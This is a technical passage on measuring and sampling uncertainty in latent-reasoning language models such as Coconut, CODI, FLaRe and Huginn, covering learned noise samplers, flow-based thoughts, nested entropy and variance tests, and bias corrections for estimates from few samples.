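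The reward depends on a decoded answer, so there is no gradient to pass back through it. *GTS* uses a policy gradient in the style of GRPO instead. The software standardises the 32 rewards and computes how probable each disturbance was under the sampler. For a Gaussian with $D$ independent coordinates, this is a sum of one-dimensional log-densities:

$$\log q(z_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \log \mathcal{N}\big(z_{k,j};\ \mu_{k,j},\ \sigma_{k,j}^2\big)$$

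The update adjusts the two networks to make disturbances from better-than-average trajectories more probable. A penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the sampler keeps the changes small. Training used 20,000 questions from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of the GSM8K training set.

### What the sampler gains in coverage

On GSM8K, coverage rose from about 35% to about 55% for Coconut and from about 48% to about 58% for CODI as the budget grew from one deterministic run to as many as 128 samples. Part of this gain comes from taking more samples, which also raises coverage for dropout and fixed noise. The learned sampler did best at moderate and large budgets, but 10% dropout was still competitive at smaller ones. With only two samples, the learned sampler slightly reduced coverage.

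The 58% CODI result is only a little above what a better-performing CODI model achieves in one run. Ouali and colleagues measured 55.6% greedy accuracy for the released 1-billion-parameter CODI model.

The learned sampler has a clearer advantage on the log-odds measure from the previous section. For Coconut, the best of 32 trajectories raised the log-odds of the correct first token by 1.84 on average, compared with 1.09 for 10% dropout. The share of questions with a clear gain was 82%, compared with 61% for dropout. For CODI, 70% of questions had a clear gain, and none of the dropout or noise settings exceeded 39%. Fixed noise often produced more distinct answers than the learned sampler at moderate budgets, but its coverage was lower. The learned sampler also kept its advantage without retraining on MultiArith, GSM-Hard and another arithmetic benchmark, SVAMP.

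### Why the sampler's spread is not a calibrated uncertainty

As *GTS* acknowledges, the sampler does not approximate uncertainty about the weights. The reward also favours overconfidence. Suppose that, given the information the sampler has about the duck question, there is a 70% chance that the answer is 18 and a 30% chance that it is 24. A calibrated sampler would lead to 18 in 70% of trajectories and be right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, for an average reward of 0.16 before the confidence term. A sampler that always led to 18 would be right with a probability of 70%, for an average reward of 0.40. Finlay and colleagues' squared-error reward for stated probabilities avoids this problem because stating the true probability gives the highest average reward.

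Training also rewards each trajectory separately. A trajectory that finds a correct answer the other 31 missed gets a large relative reward in that update, but once the sampler can find the answer reliably, nothing rewards it for keeping alternatives. Training keeps every standard deviation at or above about 0.135, a hand-set limit that prevents a complete collapse, so some of the remaining spread is still the designers' choice.

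The spread may still be useful, because questions on which the trained sampler produces several answers may well be harder. A user could test that on held-out data. But if 28 of 32 trajectories agree, that does not mean the answer has an 88% chance of being right.

### FLaRe turns noise into a thought

FLaRe, which Ouali and colleagues published in October 2026, turns noise into thoughts in a space where every written solution has a compact representation. A variational autoencoder provides this space. Its encoder, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, compresses a solution such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18" into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. Its decoder, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, learns to reconstruct the written solution from those vectors.

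A code that the model generates at test time will rarely match a real one exactly, so nearby codes should decode to the same solution. To encourage this, Ouali and colleagues replaced 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones during training and added noise and dropout to the codes. They also found that more detailed codes were harder to generate. With 32 vectors instead of eight, the decoder reproduced 99.4% of unseen solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but the final model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%.

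The flow model, another 1-billion-parameter Llama, learns to produce a code from the question. In training, the software mixes the code $c$ of a known solution with noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,c, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The mixture is pure noise at $t=0$ and the code at $t=1$. Given the question, the mixture and $t$, the model learns to predict the velocity $c - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the code. To answer a new question, it starts from fresh noise and takes 20 steps, adding a twentieth of the predicted velocity at each step. The result is the latent thought. The same model then generates the answer from the question and the thought.

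All the randomness is in the starting noise, so a new draw can give a new thought without disturbing the calculation. At every step, the model predicts one velocity with the question and one without it, and the software multiplies the difference by four to strengthen the question's influence. This technique, classifier-free guidance, usually makes samples fit the question better but vary less, so the spread of thoughts depends on the multiplier. Guidance also means that the thoughts don't exactly follow the distribution the flow model learned.

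### Why several worked solutions help

A random start does not guarantee different thoughts. Suppose the training data contain only one solution to a question, with code $c$. The velocity that minimises the squared error at any point $z_t$ is then

$$v(z_t, t) = \frac{c - z_t}{1-t}$$

which points straight at $c$ from everywhere. A model that learned this perfectly would turn every noise draw into the same thought.

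The duck question has more than one good solution. One computes 16 − 3 = 13 and then 13 − 4 = 9. Another adds the eggs Janet uses, 3 + 4 = 7, and subtracts the total from 16. If training includes both, the best velocity at first points towards the average of the two codes. As the mixture gets closer to one code than the other, the velocity turns towards that code, so different starting points can end in different solutions.

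Ouali and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions for each GSM8K-Aug question. After filtering, 216,000 new solutions remained, covering 148,000 of the 385,000 questions. With these added, direct accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0%. It was 51.7% when they instead added new questions of the same kind, and 46.3% when they added questions of a different kind. The comparison measured accuracy rather than variety, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

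On questions similar to its training data, the model often gives the same solution from every random start. In a pilot on 10,000 training questions, the median number of different decoded solutions from 16 independent noise draws per question was one. Choosing the 16 starts so that they summed to zero raised the median to two but left the share of correct solutions unchanged at 93.1%.

The filter kept only solutions that reached the reference answer, so FLaRe learns several routes to one answer, not a distribution over answers that might be wrong. When its samples disagree on a new question, at least some of the generated thoughts are wrong. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning, but nothing in training makes the share of samples that give an answer match the probability that the answer is correct.

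### The 16-sample test

The 16-sample test from the previous section, in which Coconut, CODI and PCCoT gained little coverage, also included FLaRe. Ouali and colleagues drew new noise for each FLaRe thought. For the other models, they scaled the added noise to the length of each thought vector. They tested six noise levels for each of these models and used the largest that kept single-run accuracy within two points of the undisturbed model on 500 validation questions. An arbitrary noise scale therefore doesn't explain these models' small coverage gains, although the rule excludes stronger noise that might yield more correct answers over many samples.

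A FLaRe thought can yield an answer in two ways. In the direct reading, the flow model answers from the question and the thought. In the decoded reading, the decoder writes out a full chain of thought from the code, without seeing the question, and the last number counts as the answer. Ouali and colleagues use the decoded reading only as a probe, not to produce the model's answers.

A committed error is a wrong greedy answer that every sample repeats. The table gives committed errors as a share of all greedy errors.

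| Model | Greedy | Majority vote | Coverage at 16 | Average single sample | Committed errors | Distinct answers | Noise relative to thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.0% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 33.8% | 34% | 1.89 | 2.0 |
| CODI | 55.6% | 54.9% | 59.1% | 54.6% | 51% | 1.46 | 0.5 |
| PCCoT | 54.1% | 52.2% | 54.9% | 51.9% | 58% | 1.31 | 1.0 |
| FLaRe stage 1, decoded | 61.2% | 64.4% | 77.8% | 60.1% | 6% | 3.41 | – |
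| FLaRe stage 1, direct | 55.3% | 55.6% | 67.1% | – | – | 2.68 | – |
| FLaRe stage 2, decoded | 62.6% | 64.4% | 77.3% | 62.0% | 9% | 2.89 | – |
| FLaRe stage 2, direct | 59.1% | 58.2% | 66.2% | – | – | 1.93 | – |

For Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, adding noise lowered accuracy by between one and just over two points per run, and voting recovered less than one point. Coconut lost only 2.2 points when the noise vectors were twice as long as its latent thoughts. This fits the earlier evidence that the Llama version depends only weakly on its latent thoughts, so stable answers from this model are weak evidence about its latent reasoning.

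The committed-error rates look very different for Coconut and CODI, but Coconut makes more errors overall. Committed errors occur on about 22% of all test questions for Coconut, 23% for CODI and 27% for PCCoT. On these questions, 16 noisy trajectories would unanimously support a wrong answer. Stronger noise or more samples would break some of this agreement and lower these rates.

With the decoded reading, FLaRe makes committed errors on only about 2% of all questions after stage 1 and 3% after stage 2. After stage 1, FLaRe never found the right answer on 22% of questions, but its samples disagreed with each other on nearly all of these. CODI never found the right answer on 41% of questions, and it gave the same wrong answer every time on more than half of these.

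The decoded results do not fairly measure what latent reasoning can do by itself. The decoder has three times as many parameters as the flow model and generates the steps in text, so it can turn a slightly wrong code into a well-formed solution. Decoding is also slow, taking 959 milliseconds per answer, compared with 461 for a direct answer at 20 steps and 267 for ordinary text reasoning. A user who can wait that long could sample text chains instead.

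The direct reading is the better comparison with Coconut. Coverage rose by 11.8 points after stage 1 and 7.1 after stage 2, still more than for any of the models with added noise. But voting gained only 0.3 points after stage 1 and lost 0.9 after stage 2. The loss is about 12 of 1,319 questions and may be partly due to chance. FLaRe's "greedy" result comes from one random noise draw, which in the decoded reading happened to do 0.6 to 1.1 points better than the average draw. If the same draw was also lucky in the direct reading, voting did about as well as an average sample. Either way, there is no good evidence that voting helps.

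Stage 2 may reduce the variety of direct answers because it trains the model to reach the correct answer from its own thoughts with the question still visible. Given thoughts from an unrelated question, the model still answered 21.6% of questions correctly after stage 2, compared with 5.9% after stage 1, so it relies more on the question. Different thoughts then have less effect on the answer, and the number of distinct direct answers falls from 2.68 to 1.93, almost the same as for noisy Coconut. Ouali and colleagues report committed-error rates only for the decoded reading, so it is unclear how often variation in the direct answers exposes a mistake.

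### CoLaR and the choice of loss

CoLaR generated thoughts probabilistically before either of these methods did. In *Think Silently, Think Fast*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) train it to predict the next compressed piece of the written reasoning. A small network called the latent head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate, and the model samples its next thought from the resulting distribution. Whether $\sigma$ reflects uncertainty depends on the loss.

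The standard choice is the negative log-likelihood of the true value $e$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{(e-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

It is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error, so a well-trained head would predict a wider spread when the next piece of reasoning is harder to predict. This spread would still measure uncertainty about the reasoning, not the answer, because correct solutions can order their steps differently.

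Tan and colleagues found that this loss added too much randomness on easy arithmetic, so they replaced it there with a squared error plus a bonus for entropy. Averaged over the noise, and leaving out constants, that loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (e-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2 - \alpha\log\sigma$$

The term with $e$ no longer contains $\sigma$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 = \alpha/2$ for every question, thought and coordinate. At its optimum, this version of CoLaR adds noise of a fixed scale, which the user set by choosing $\alpha$, even though a network outputs $\sigma$.

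With a 1-billion-parameter Llama and two tokens per thought, the version with the entropy bonus reached 40.1% on GSM8K and a deterministic head reached 39.7%. The likelihood loss, which makes the spread informative, reached 32.3%. On the harder MATH benchmark, Tan and colleagues trained with the likelihood loss and then with reinforcement learning, which can reward some sampled trajectories over others. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.9% to 14.3%.

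### Sampling in proportion to reward

Maximising a reward tends to concentrate a sampler on a few trajectories. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, train theirs to choose each trajectory with a probability proportional to its reward. Like CoLaR, their model draws each thought from a Gaussian with a predicted mean and variance, and it can stop after any thought. A trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ thoughts has the reward

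$$R(\tau) = \big(\mathbb{I}[\text{correct}] + \bar{p}\big)\, e^{-0.03\,T}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the model gives the correct answer after that trajectory. Take two trajectories of equal length. One leads to the correct answer, with $\bar{p} = 0.9$, and the other to a wrong one, with $\bar{p} = 0.1$. Their rewards are in the ratio 1.9 to 0.1, so the sampler should favour the correct trajectory 19 to 1. Two equally good trajectories should come up equally often, which gives the model a reason to keep both.

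This objective preserves variety better than a reward given only for the best result, but its target distribution depends on the correct answer, which the sampler does not have at test time. A spread over several good ways of reaching 18 also does not imply uncertainty about whether the answer is 18.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37.1% with one latent chain to 38.1% with five and 38.7% with ten. These runs also sampled the answer tokens at temperature 0.9, so part of the gain may come from averaging out the randomness in answer sampling.

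Zou, Huang and colleagues also report that their sampler has more entropy per thought than CoLaR's (0.024 compared with 0.013) and suggest that CoLaR's trajectories may have collapsed. The numbers hardly support this. Their measure is the differential entropy of the Gaussian, so a difference of 0.011 nats per coordinate means a standard deviation only about 1% larger. If the entropy is summed over all coordinates, the difference in standard deviation is even smaller. The entropy difference also doesn't show whether the answers differ.

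### Recurrent models that start from random numbers

Huginn-3.5B, a model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained from scratch, does not produce a series of thoughts between question and answer. It runs the same block of layers many times, typically 32, before it outputs a token. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the embedded input $e$ again on every pass:

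$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

Geiping and colleagues start the loop from a random state to encourage it to settle into the same final state wherever it begins, a property called path independence. The random start also makes it easy to sample different trajectories, but if path independence were perfect, every start would give the same answer distribution, and between-trajectory uncertainty would be zero even on questions the model gets wrong.

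In practice, the random start can affect the answer. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, ran Huginn from 100 random starts on each problem in a school arithmetic set and a programming set. They plotted the trajectories for problems that had both correct and wrong answers. Correct trajectories stayed fairly close together, while wrong ones were more scattered and ended elsewhere. The plots cover only these problems, so they can't show how often all 100 starts lead to the same mistake.

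Majority voting over different starts raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 32.6% to 33.3% and lowered it on SVAMP from 51.7% to 51.1%. A classifier that Du and colleagues trained to recognise good trajectories reached 38.5% on GSM8K, so the samples contained correct answers that majority voting did not select.

A user might instead check whether the answer stays the same as the loop continues. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) found that Huginn's answer does stop changing, but that this doesn't depend on the question's difficulty. The loop can settle on a guess, so a stable answer is not evidence that the model has solved the problem.

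## Estimating how much uncertainty lies in the trajectory

Dropout, added noise or a learned sampler can produce different trajectories. A nested test can then separate the spread in answers caused by the trajectories from the spread caused by random draws at the answer stage, by looking at the whole answer distribution after each trajectory. Sampling one answer per trajectory isn't enough, because either source can make two runs disagree.

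### The nested test

For each question:

1. The model computes $K$ trajectories, and the software saves its state at the end of each.
2. The user turns off any dropout or noise, so that the answer stage is the same for all of them.
3. From each saved state, the user reads off the probabilities of the possible answers, or draws $M$ answers at a stated temperature and counts them.
4. The user compares the average entropy of the $K$ answer distributions with the entropy of their average.

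If $p_k(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after trajectory $k$, the estimators are

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar p(a) &= \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(a) \\
\hat H_{\text{total}} &= H(\bar p) \\
\hat H_{\text{within}} &= \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) \\
\hat I_{\text{between}} &= \hat H_{\text{total}} - \hat H_{\text{within}}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line estimates the mutual information between trajectory and answer. It is also the Jensen–Shannon divergence among all $K$ distributions, which *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) defines for any number of distributions and any weights. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applies the same split to networks trained from different random seeds and measures their disagreement as the divergence divided by the total entropy.

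Suppose four equally likely trajectories lead to answer A with these probabilities, and otherwise to B:

| Trajectory | Probability of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| Average distribution | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |

The average entropy within a trajectory is 0.47 bits, so 0.41 of the 0.88 bits, or 47%, come from differences between trajectories. A user who samples only from trajectory 1 sees 90% confidence in A, and one who samples only from trajectory 4 sees 90% confidence in B, although the average over trajectories is 70% for A.

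Decoding one greedy answer per trajectory can overstate or understate the between-trajectory uncertainty. In this example, the greedy answers are A, A, A and B, which have an entropy of 0.81 bits, nearly twice the between-trajectory uncertainty. If the probability of A under trajectory 4 were 55% instead, all four greedy answers would be A and their entropy would be zero, but the between-trajectory uncertainty would still be about 0.10 bits.

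For a whole benchmark, averaging the two entropies over the questions before taking their ratio is safer than averaging each question's ratio. When the model is nearly certain on a question, both entropies are close to zero and their ratio can be almost anything.

### Why few answers per trajectory exaggerate the trajectory's share

Entropy estimated by counting sampled answers, instead of reading the model's probabilities, is too low on average. With only one answer per trajectory, the observed distribution puts 100% on that answer, so its entropy is zero however unsure the model was. If a trajectory gives answer A a probability of 90%, ten sampled answers will all be A about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will again be zero.

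The total entropy is underestimated by much less, because its estimate uses all $KM$ answers together. Subtracting the within-trajectory term from the total therefore overestimates the trajectories' contribution by the difference between the two errors. The next table shows the average estimates for the four trajectories above, with shares calculated from those averages.

| Answers per trajectory | Total | Within | Between | Share between |
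|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Exact probabilities | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 47% |

The bias can also make the estimated between-trajectory uncertainty positive when the true value is zero. If all four trajectories gave A a probability of 70%, the estimate from ten answers per trajectory would still be about 0.06 bits.

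Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure how much information a brain signal carries about a stimulus. They present each stimulus several times and compare the variability within stimuli with the total. Here, a stimulus corresponds to a trajectory and a repeated trial to an answer. In *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG*, Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009) simulated signals with 36 possible responses. Estimates from uncorrected counts needed about 100 trials per stimulus for each possible response before the bias became negligible. For a model with 16 plausible answers to a question, that would mean 1,600 answers per trajectory. The number needed is probably lower, since the simulated responses were equally common overall and a model usually concentrates on a few answers.

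Adding trajectories doesn't solve this. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) points out that when the number of inner samples is fixed, adding outer samples doesn't remove the bias in each inner term. With 1,000 trajectories and one answer from each, the trajectory's measured share of the uncertainty would still be 100%.

### Using exact probabilities or correcting the counts

The simplest remedy is to calculate the answer probabilities from the saved logits, as described earlier, instead of sampling answers. The bottom row of the table then requires no repeated draws.

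If the user can only see sampled answers, a correction helps. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use one from ecology, where researchers estimate the diversity of a habitat from a limited catch. It starts from the number of answers that occur exactly once, $f_1$. Many such answers suggest that others have yet to appear. The estimated probability that the next draw repeats an answer already seen is

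$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{M}$$

(Ecologists call this coverage, but it has nothing to do with pass@N.) The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks every observed frequency $\hat p_a$ to $\tilde p_a = \hat C\hat p_a$, which leaves room for unseen answers. It then gives more weight to rare answers, because a sample could easily have missed them:

$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_a \frac{\tilde p_a \log \tilde p_a}{1-(1-\tilde p_a)^M}$$

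For the four-trajectory example with ten answers each, this correction raises the average within-trajectory estimate from 0.38 to 0.51 bits. The new estimate is slightly too high, but it is closer to the true value of 0.47 bits than the plain-count estimate, which was too low. The estimated between-trajectory share falls from 56% to about 42%. The formula fails when all $M$ answers are different, because $\hat C$ is then zero.

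McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on question answering with ten samples from each of five ordinary language models. They measured error against an entropy estimate that used 100 samples and the models' probabilities. For Gemma-2-9B, switching from plain counts to Chao–Shen reduced the mean squared error from 1.64 to 0.96 on the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, but only from 0.46 to 0.39 on HotpotQA. Their own version, which estimates the number of unseen answers differently, reduced the errors further, to 0.78 and 0.30. Ten samples are therefore enough for a useful correction but not for a precise entropy estimate.

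Another approach uses the way the bias shrinks as $M$ grows. Magri and colleagues fit a curve of the form

$$\hat H(M) \approx H + \frac{c_1}{M} + \frac{c_2}{M^2}$$

to estimates from all the data, half of it and a quarter of it. A straight-line version keeps only the $c_1$ term and needs two estimates. In the example, ten answers per trajectory give an average of 0.385 bits and five give 0.316, so the corrected value is 2 × 0.385 − 0.316 = 0.454 bits. This is closer than Chao–Shen here, but doubling one noisy estimate and subtracting another makes individual results more variable. With corrections, Magri and colleagues needed only about three trials per possible response, compared with 100 for plain counts.

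Shuffling the answers tests whether the trajectories differ at all. The user pools the $KM$ answers to a question, reassigns them to the trajectories at random and recalculates the between-trajectory term. Repeating this many times shows how large the term gets by chance. If the real value lies well inside that range, the test gives no evidence that the trajectory affects the answers. Magri and colleagues found that subtracting the shuffled average as a correction removed far too much from their uncorrected estimates. Shuffling spreads many different responses over every stimulus, which makes each distribution harder to sample than the real one. The subtraction worked much better after another correction had removed most of the bias.

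### Too few trajectories have the opposite effect

Exact answer probabilities remove the bias from small $M$, but the user still sees only a sample of trajectories. Suppose three quarters of a model's possible trajectories behave like trajectory 1 and one quarter like trajectory 4. In a random sample of four, all the trajectories are of the same kind 32% of the time, so the measured between-trajectory uncertainty is zero. On average, the estimate from four trajectories is 0.31 bits, while the true value is 0.41 bits.

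This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$, to about 0.01 bits with 32 trajectories. Halving the sample also corrects for it in this example. Two trajectories give 0.199 bits on average and four give 0.305, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 0.305 − 0.199 = 0.411, almost exactly the true value. A small $K$ makes the estimated differences between trajectories too small, while a small $M$ makes them too large, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

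The corrections address only sampling error, so the estimate still needs the dropout rate or noise scale next to it.

### Dividing a budget between trajectories and answers

Variance is easier to estimate than entropy, because its bias has an exact correction. Let $\hat p_k$ be the share of the $M$ answers from trajectory $k$ that are A, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
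\hat W &= \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k) \\
\hat B &= \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (\hat p_k-\bar p)^2 - \frac{\hat W}{M}
\end{aligned}$$

estimate the variance within and between trajectories without bias from as few as two answers per trajectory. The subtraction in the second line removes the part of the spread that comes only from answer sampling. $\hat B$ can turn out negative by chance, and a user who averages over questions should leave such values in, since setting them to zero would bring back an upward bias.

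In the four-trajectory example, the true variance is 0.12 between trajectories and 0.09 within them. Differences between trajectories therefore account for 57% of the variance, compared with 47% of the entropy. The two measures weigh probabilities differently, so anyone reporting a share should say which measure they used.

The variances also show how precisely a given budget estimates the average probability of A. The share of A among $M$ answers from one randomly chosen trajectory has variance $B + W/M$. Averaging over $K$ independent trajectories divides this by $K$:

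$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{KM}$$

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same formula for several responses to each of several prompts. For the example, it gives

| Trajectories | Answers from each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.121 | 35 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.021 | 14 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 | 11 points |
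| 100 | 1 | 0.002 | 5 points |

Ten answers from ten trajectories are far more informative than a hundred from one. Drawing a hundred answers from one trajectory reduces the within-trajectory part of the estimate's variance to almost zero, but the full between-trajectory variance of 0.12 remains, so drawing a thousand would hardly help.

A new trajectory does take more computation than another answer. If the latent steps of a trajectory cost $c_z$ and an answer costs $c_a$, the most efficient number of answers per trajectory is

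$$M^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_z}{c_a}}$$

With the earlier count of six passes for the thoughts and three for the answer, this gives $\sqrt{0.75 \times 2} \approx 1.2$, so one answer per trajectory is about right. Sampling one answer per trajectory is best for estimating the average distribution, but estimating how much of the uncertainty lies in the trajectory requires at least two answers from each trajectory.

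When we estimate entropies from sampled answers, the number of answers per trajectory has to grow with the number of trajectories. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) gives an error bound for nested estimates that is tightest when the number of outer samples (here, trajectories) is proportional to the square of the number of inner samples (answers per trajectory). As a rule of thumb, this would split 1,000 answers across 100 trajectories, with ten answers each. The bound assumes a smooth function, and entropy is not smooth where a probability is zero, so the corrections above are still worthwhile.

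A benchmark's questions are themselves a sample, which adds another source of variation to its results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to one question. An error bar for the average between-trajectory share should reflect both, for instance by recalculating the average on random resamples of the questions.

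### Comparing text and latent reasoning

No published work appears to have run the full nested test on Coconut. The nearest measurement is in *GTS*, which sampled 32 trajectories per GSM8K question and compared each one with the model's deterministic trajectory. For two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

It reaches its maximum, 1 bit or 0.69 nats, if no answer has a positive probability under both. (*GTS* doesn't state which unit it uses.)

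Here $p$ is the distribution over the first answer token after a sampled trajectory, and $q$ is the one after the deterministic trajectory. The best-of-32 rise in log-odds, used earlier to compare dropout settings, is what *GTS* calls the sampling gain. With $p^*(\tau)$ for the probability of the correct first token after trajectory $\tau$, it is

$$\text{SG} = \max_{n \le 32}\left[\log\frac{p^*(\tau_n)}{1-p^*(\tau_n)} - \log\frac{p^*(\tau_{\text{det}})}{1-p^*(\tau_{\text{det}})}\right]$$

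The next table sets the earlier Coconut figures beside those for text reasoning.

| Model | Source of variation | Divergence | Average sampling gain | Questions with a gain above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text reasoning | Tokens at temperature 1 | 0.29 | 9.94 | 62% |
| GPT-2, text reasoning | Dropout 0.1 | 0.30 | 9.64 | 58% |
| GPT-2, text reasoning | Dropout 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.89 | 57% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Dropout 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 61% |
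| Coconut, GPT-2 | Dropout 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.87 | 40% |

The text model draws tokens from probabilities it learned, while Coconut's divergence depends on the dropout rate the user sets. The difference between 0.29 for text and 0.05 for Coconut therefore doesn't show that Coconut has lost five sixths of the uncertainty in text reasoning. Strong dropout raised Coconut's divergence almost to the text figure, but it also made the answers worse, so much of that increase is probably damage to the calculation and not a choice between plausible routes.

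With both models at 10% dropout, the divergence is 0.30 for the text model and 0.05 for Coconut. This comparison seems fairer, but the text model still computes many more steps under dropout than Coconut's six, and each changed word becomes input to the next step. The larger divergence may reflect the length of the written solution as much as the way the model reasons.

Measuring divergence from the deterministic trajectory is also a problem because the result depends on which trajectory the deterministic run resembles. In the four-trajectory example, if the deterministic run behaves like trajectory 1, the average divergence from it is 0.13 bits, because three trajectories match it and only one differs. If it behaves like trajectory 4, the average is 0.40 bits. The between-trajectory uncertainty is 0.41 bits in both cases. If dropout moved every trajectory to the same new distribution, the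 divergence could be large even though the trajectories didn't differ from each other.

The figures also cover only the first token, so they miss any disagreement that starts later in a number. The sampling gain doesn't measure this disagreement either, because it depends only on the best sample, so one improved trajectory out of 32 counts as much as 32 equally improved ones.

The gains suggest that the two models' uncertainty lies in different places. About the same share of questions improved clearly with text sampling as with mild dropout in Coconut, but the average gain was nine times as large for text. This is probably because a finished written solution almost determines the answer, so a good chain can raise the correct token's probability from near zero to near one. Coconut's answer distribution is usually less extreme after any one trajectory.

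The distributions that *GTS* computed would be enough for a nested test on the first token. The test would require only the average entropy of the 32 distributions and the entropy of their average.

### A nested measurement on soft-token thoughts

A different kind of latent model has been through something very close to the nested test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, train Qwen2.5 models to reason in soft tokens, which are weighted averages of token embeddings, as in CoT2. To vary the thoughts, the software adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits before the softmax:

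$$q = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell + g}{\tau}\right)$$

At a very low temperature $\tau$, this noise would pick single tokens with exactly their ordinary softmax probabilities. The randomness therefore depends on the model's own probabilities, unlike noise added to a Coconut vector, though the user still chooses the temperature.

For each of 256 GSM8K test questions, Zhao and colleagues sampled several latent sequences, fixed the state after each one and drew many answers from it. They scored each answer as right or wrong, then compared the variance in scores between latent sequences with the variance among answers from the same sequence.

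| Model | Thoughts per question | Answers per thought | Between | Within | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4 | 40 | 0.0244 | 0.0376 | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4 | 40 | 0.0043 | 0.0568 | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32 | 64 | 0.0065 | 0.0583 | 10% |

Before training, sampling only answers from a single thought would have missed about two fifths of the variance in correctness. Training made the thoughts much more similar in quality, and most of the remaining variance came from the answer stage.

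The low shares after training may be slightly too high. With four thoughts, the between-trajectory variance is computed from averages over 32 held-out answers, and sampling variance in those averages adds about 0.0568 / 32 = 0.0018 to it. Unless Zhao and colleagues subtracted this amount, the true share is closer to 4% than 7%.

A small share also doesn't mean that the thoughts all lead to the same answer. If half the thoughts on the duck problem led to 20 and half to 24, every answer would be wrong and the variance in correctness would be zero, but the entropy between trajectories would be one bit. Committed errors, where every thought leads to the same wrong answer, add nothing to either measure. A soft-token Qwen model also differs from Coconut in its thoughts, its training and its source of randomness, so none of these percentages carries over to Coconut.

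### Why more answers helped training

Latent Thought Credit uses the same arrangement for training. For every question, the model samples $K$ thoughts and $M$ answers from each, and the average reward of a thought's answers determines whether training makes that thought more likely. With eight answers per question in total, Qwen2.5-3B reached 84.46% on GSM8K using two thoughts and four answers each, and 82.49% using four thoughts and two answers each.

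This differs from the variance formula, which favours more trajectories, because comparing thoughts during training requires an accurate score for each one. The formula gives the variance of an estimate of the average probability of A. In the four-trajectory example, that variance is 0.071 with two trajectories and four answers each, and 0.041 with four trajectories and two answers each.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, analyse this for written thoughts. Training compares each thought's average reward with the group and divides by the spread between thoughts. As the number of thoughts grows, the noise variance in a thought's score approaches

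$$\frac{W_k}{M\,B}$$

where $W_k$ is the variance of the rewards for answers from that thought. $K$ has dropped out, so sampling more thoughts can't push the noise below this level, while doubling $M$ halves it. In the four-trajectory example, with A as the rewarded answer, the noise variance is 0.75 with one answer per trajectory and 0.19 with four.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For the trained model, the mean squared error of a thought's score fell from 0.058 with one answer to 0.009 with eight, close to the expected $1/M$ decline. Ranking the thoughts was still difficult because they had become so similar in quality. The error in ordering pairs of thoughts fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, where random guessing would give 0.5.

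The gap between 84.46% and 82.49% therefore reflects how well each arrangement trains the model and doesn't measure what share of the uncertainty lies between thoughts. The best-scoring arrangement also changed with the budget. With 16 answers per question, four thoughts with four answers each reached 85.15%, compared with 84.52% for two thoughts with eight answers each and 83.10% for eight thoughts with two answers each.

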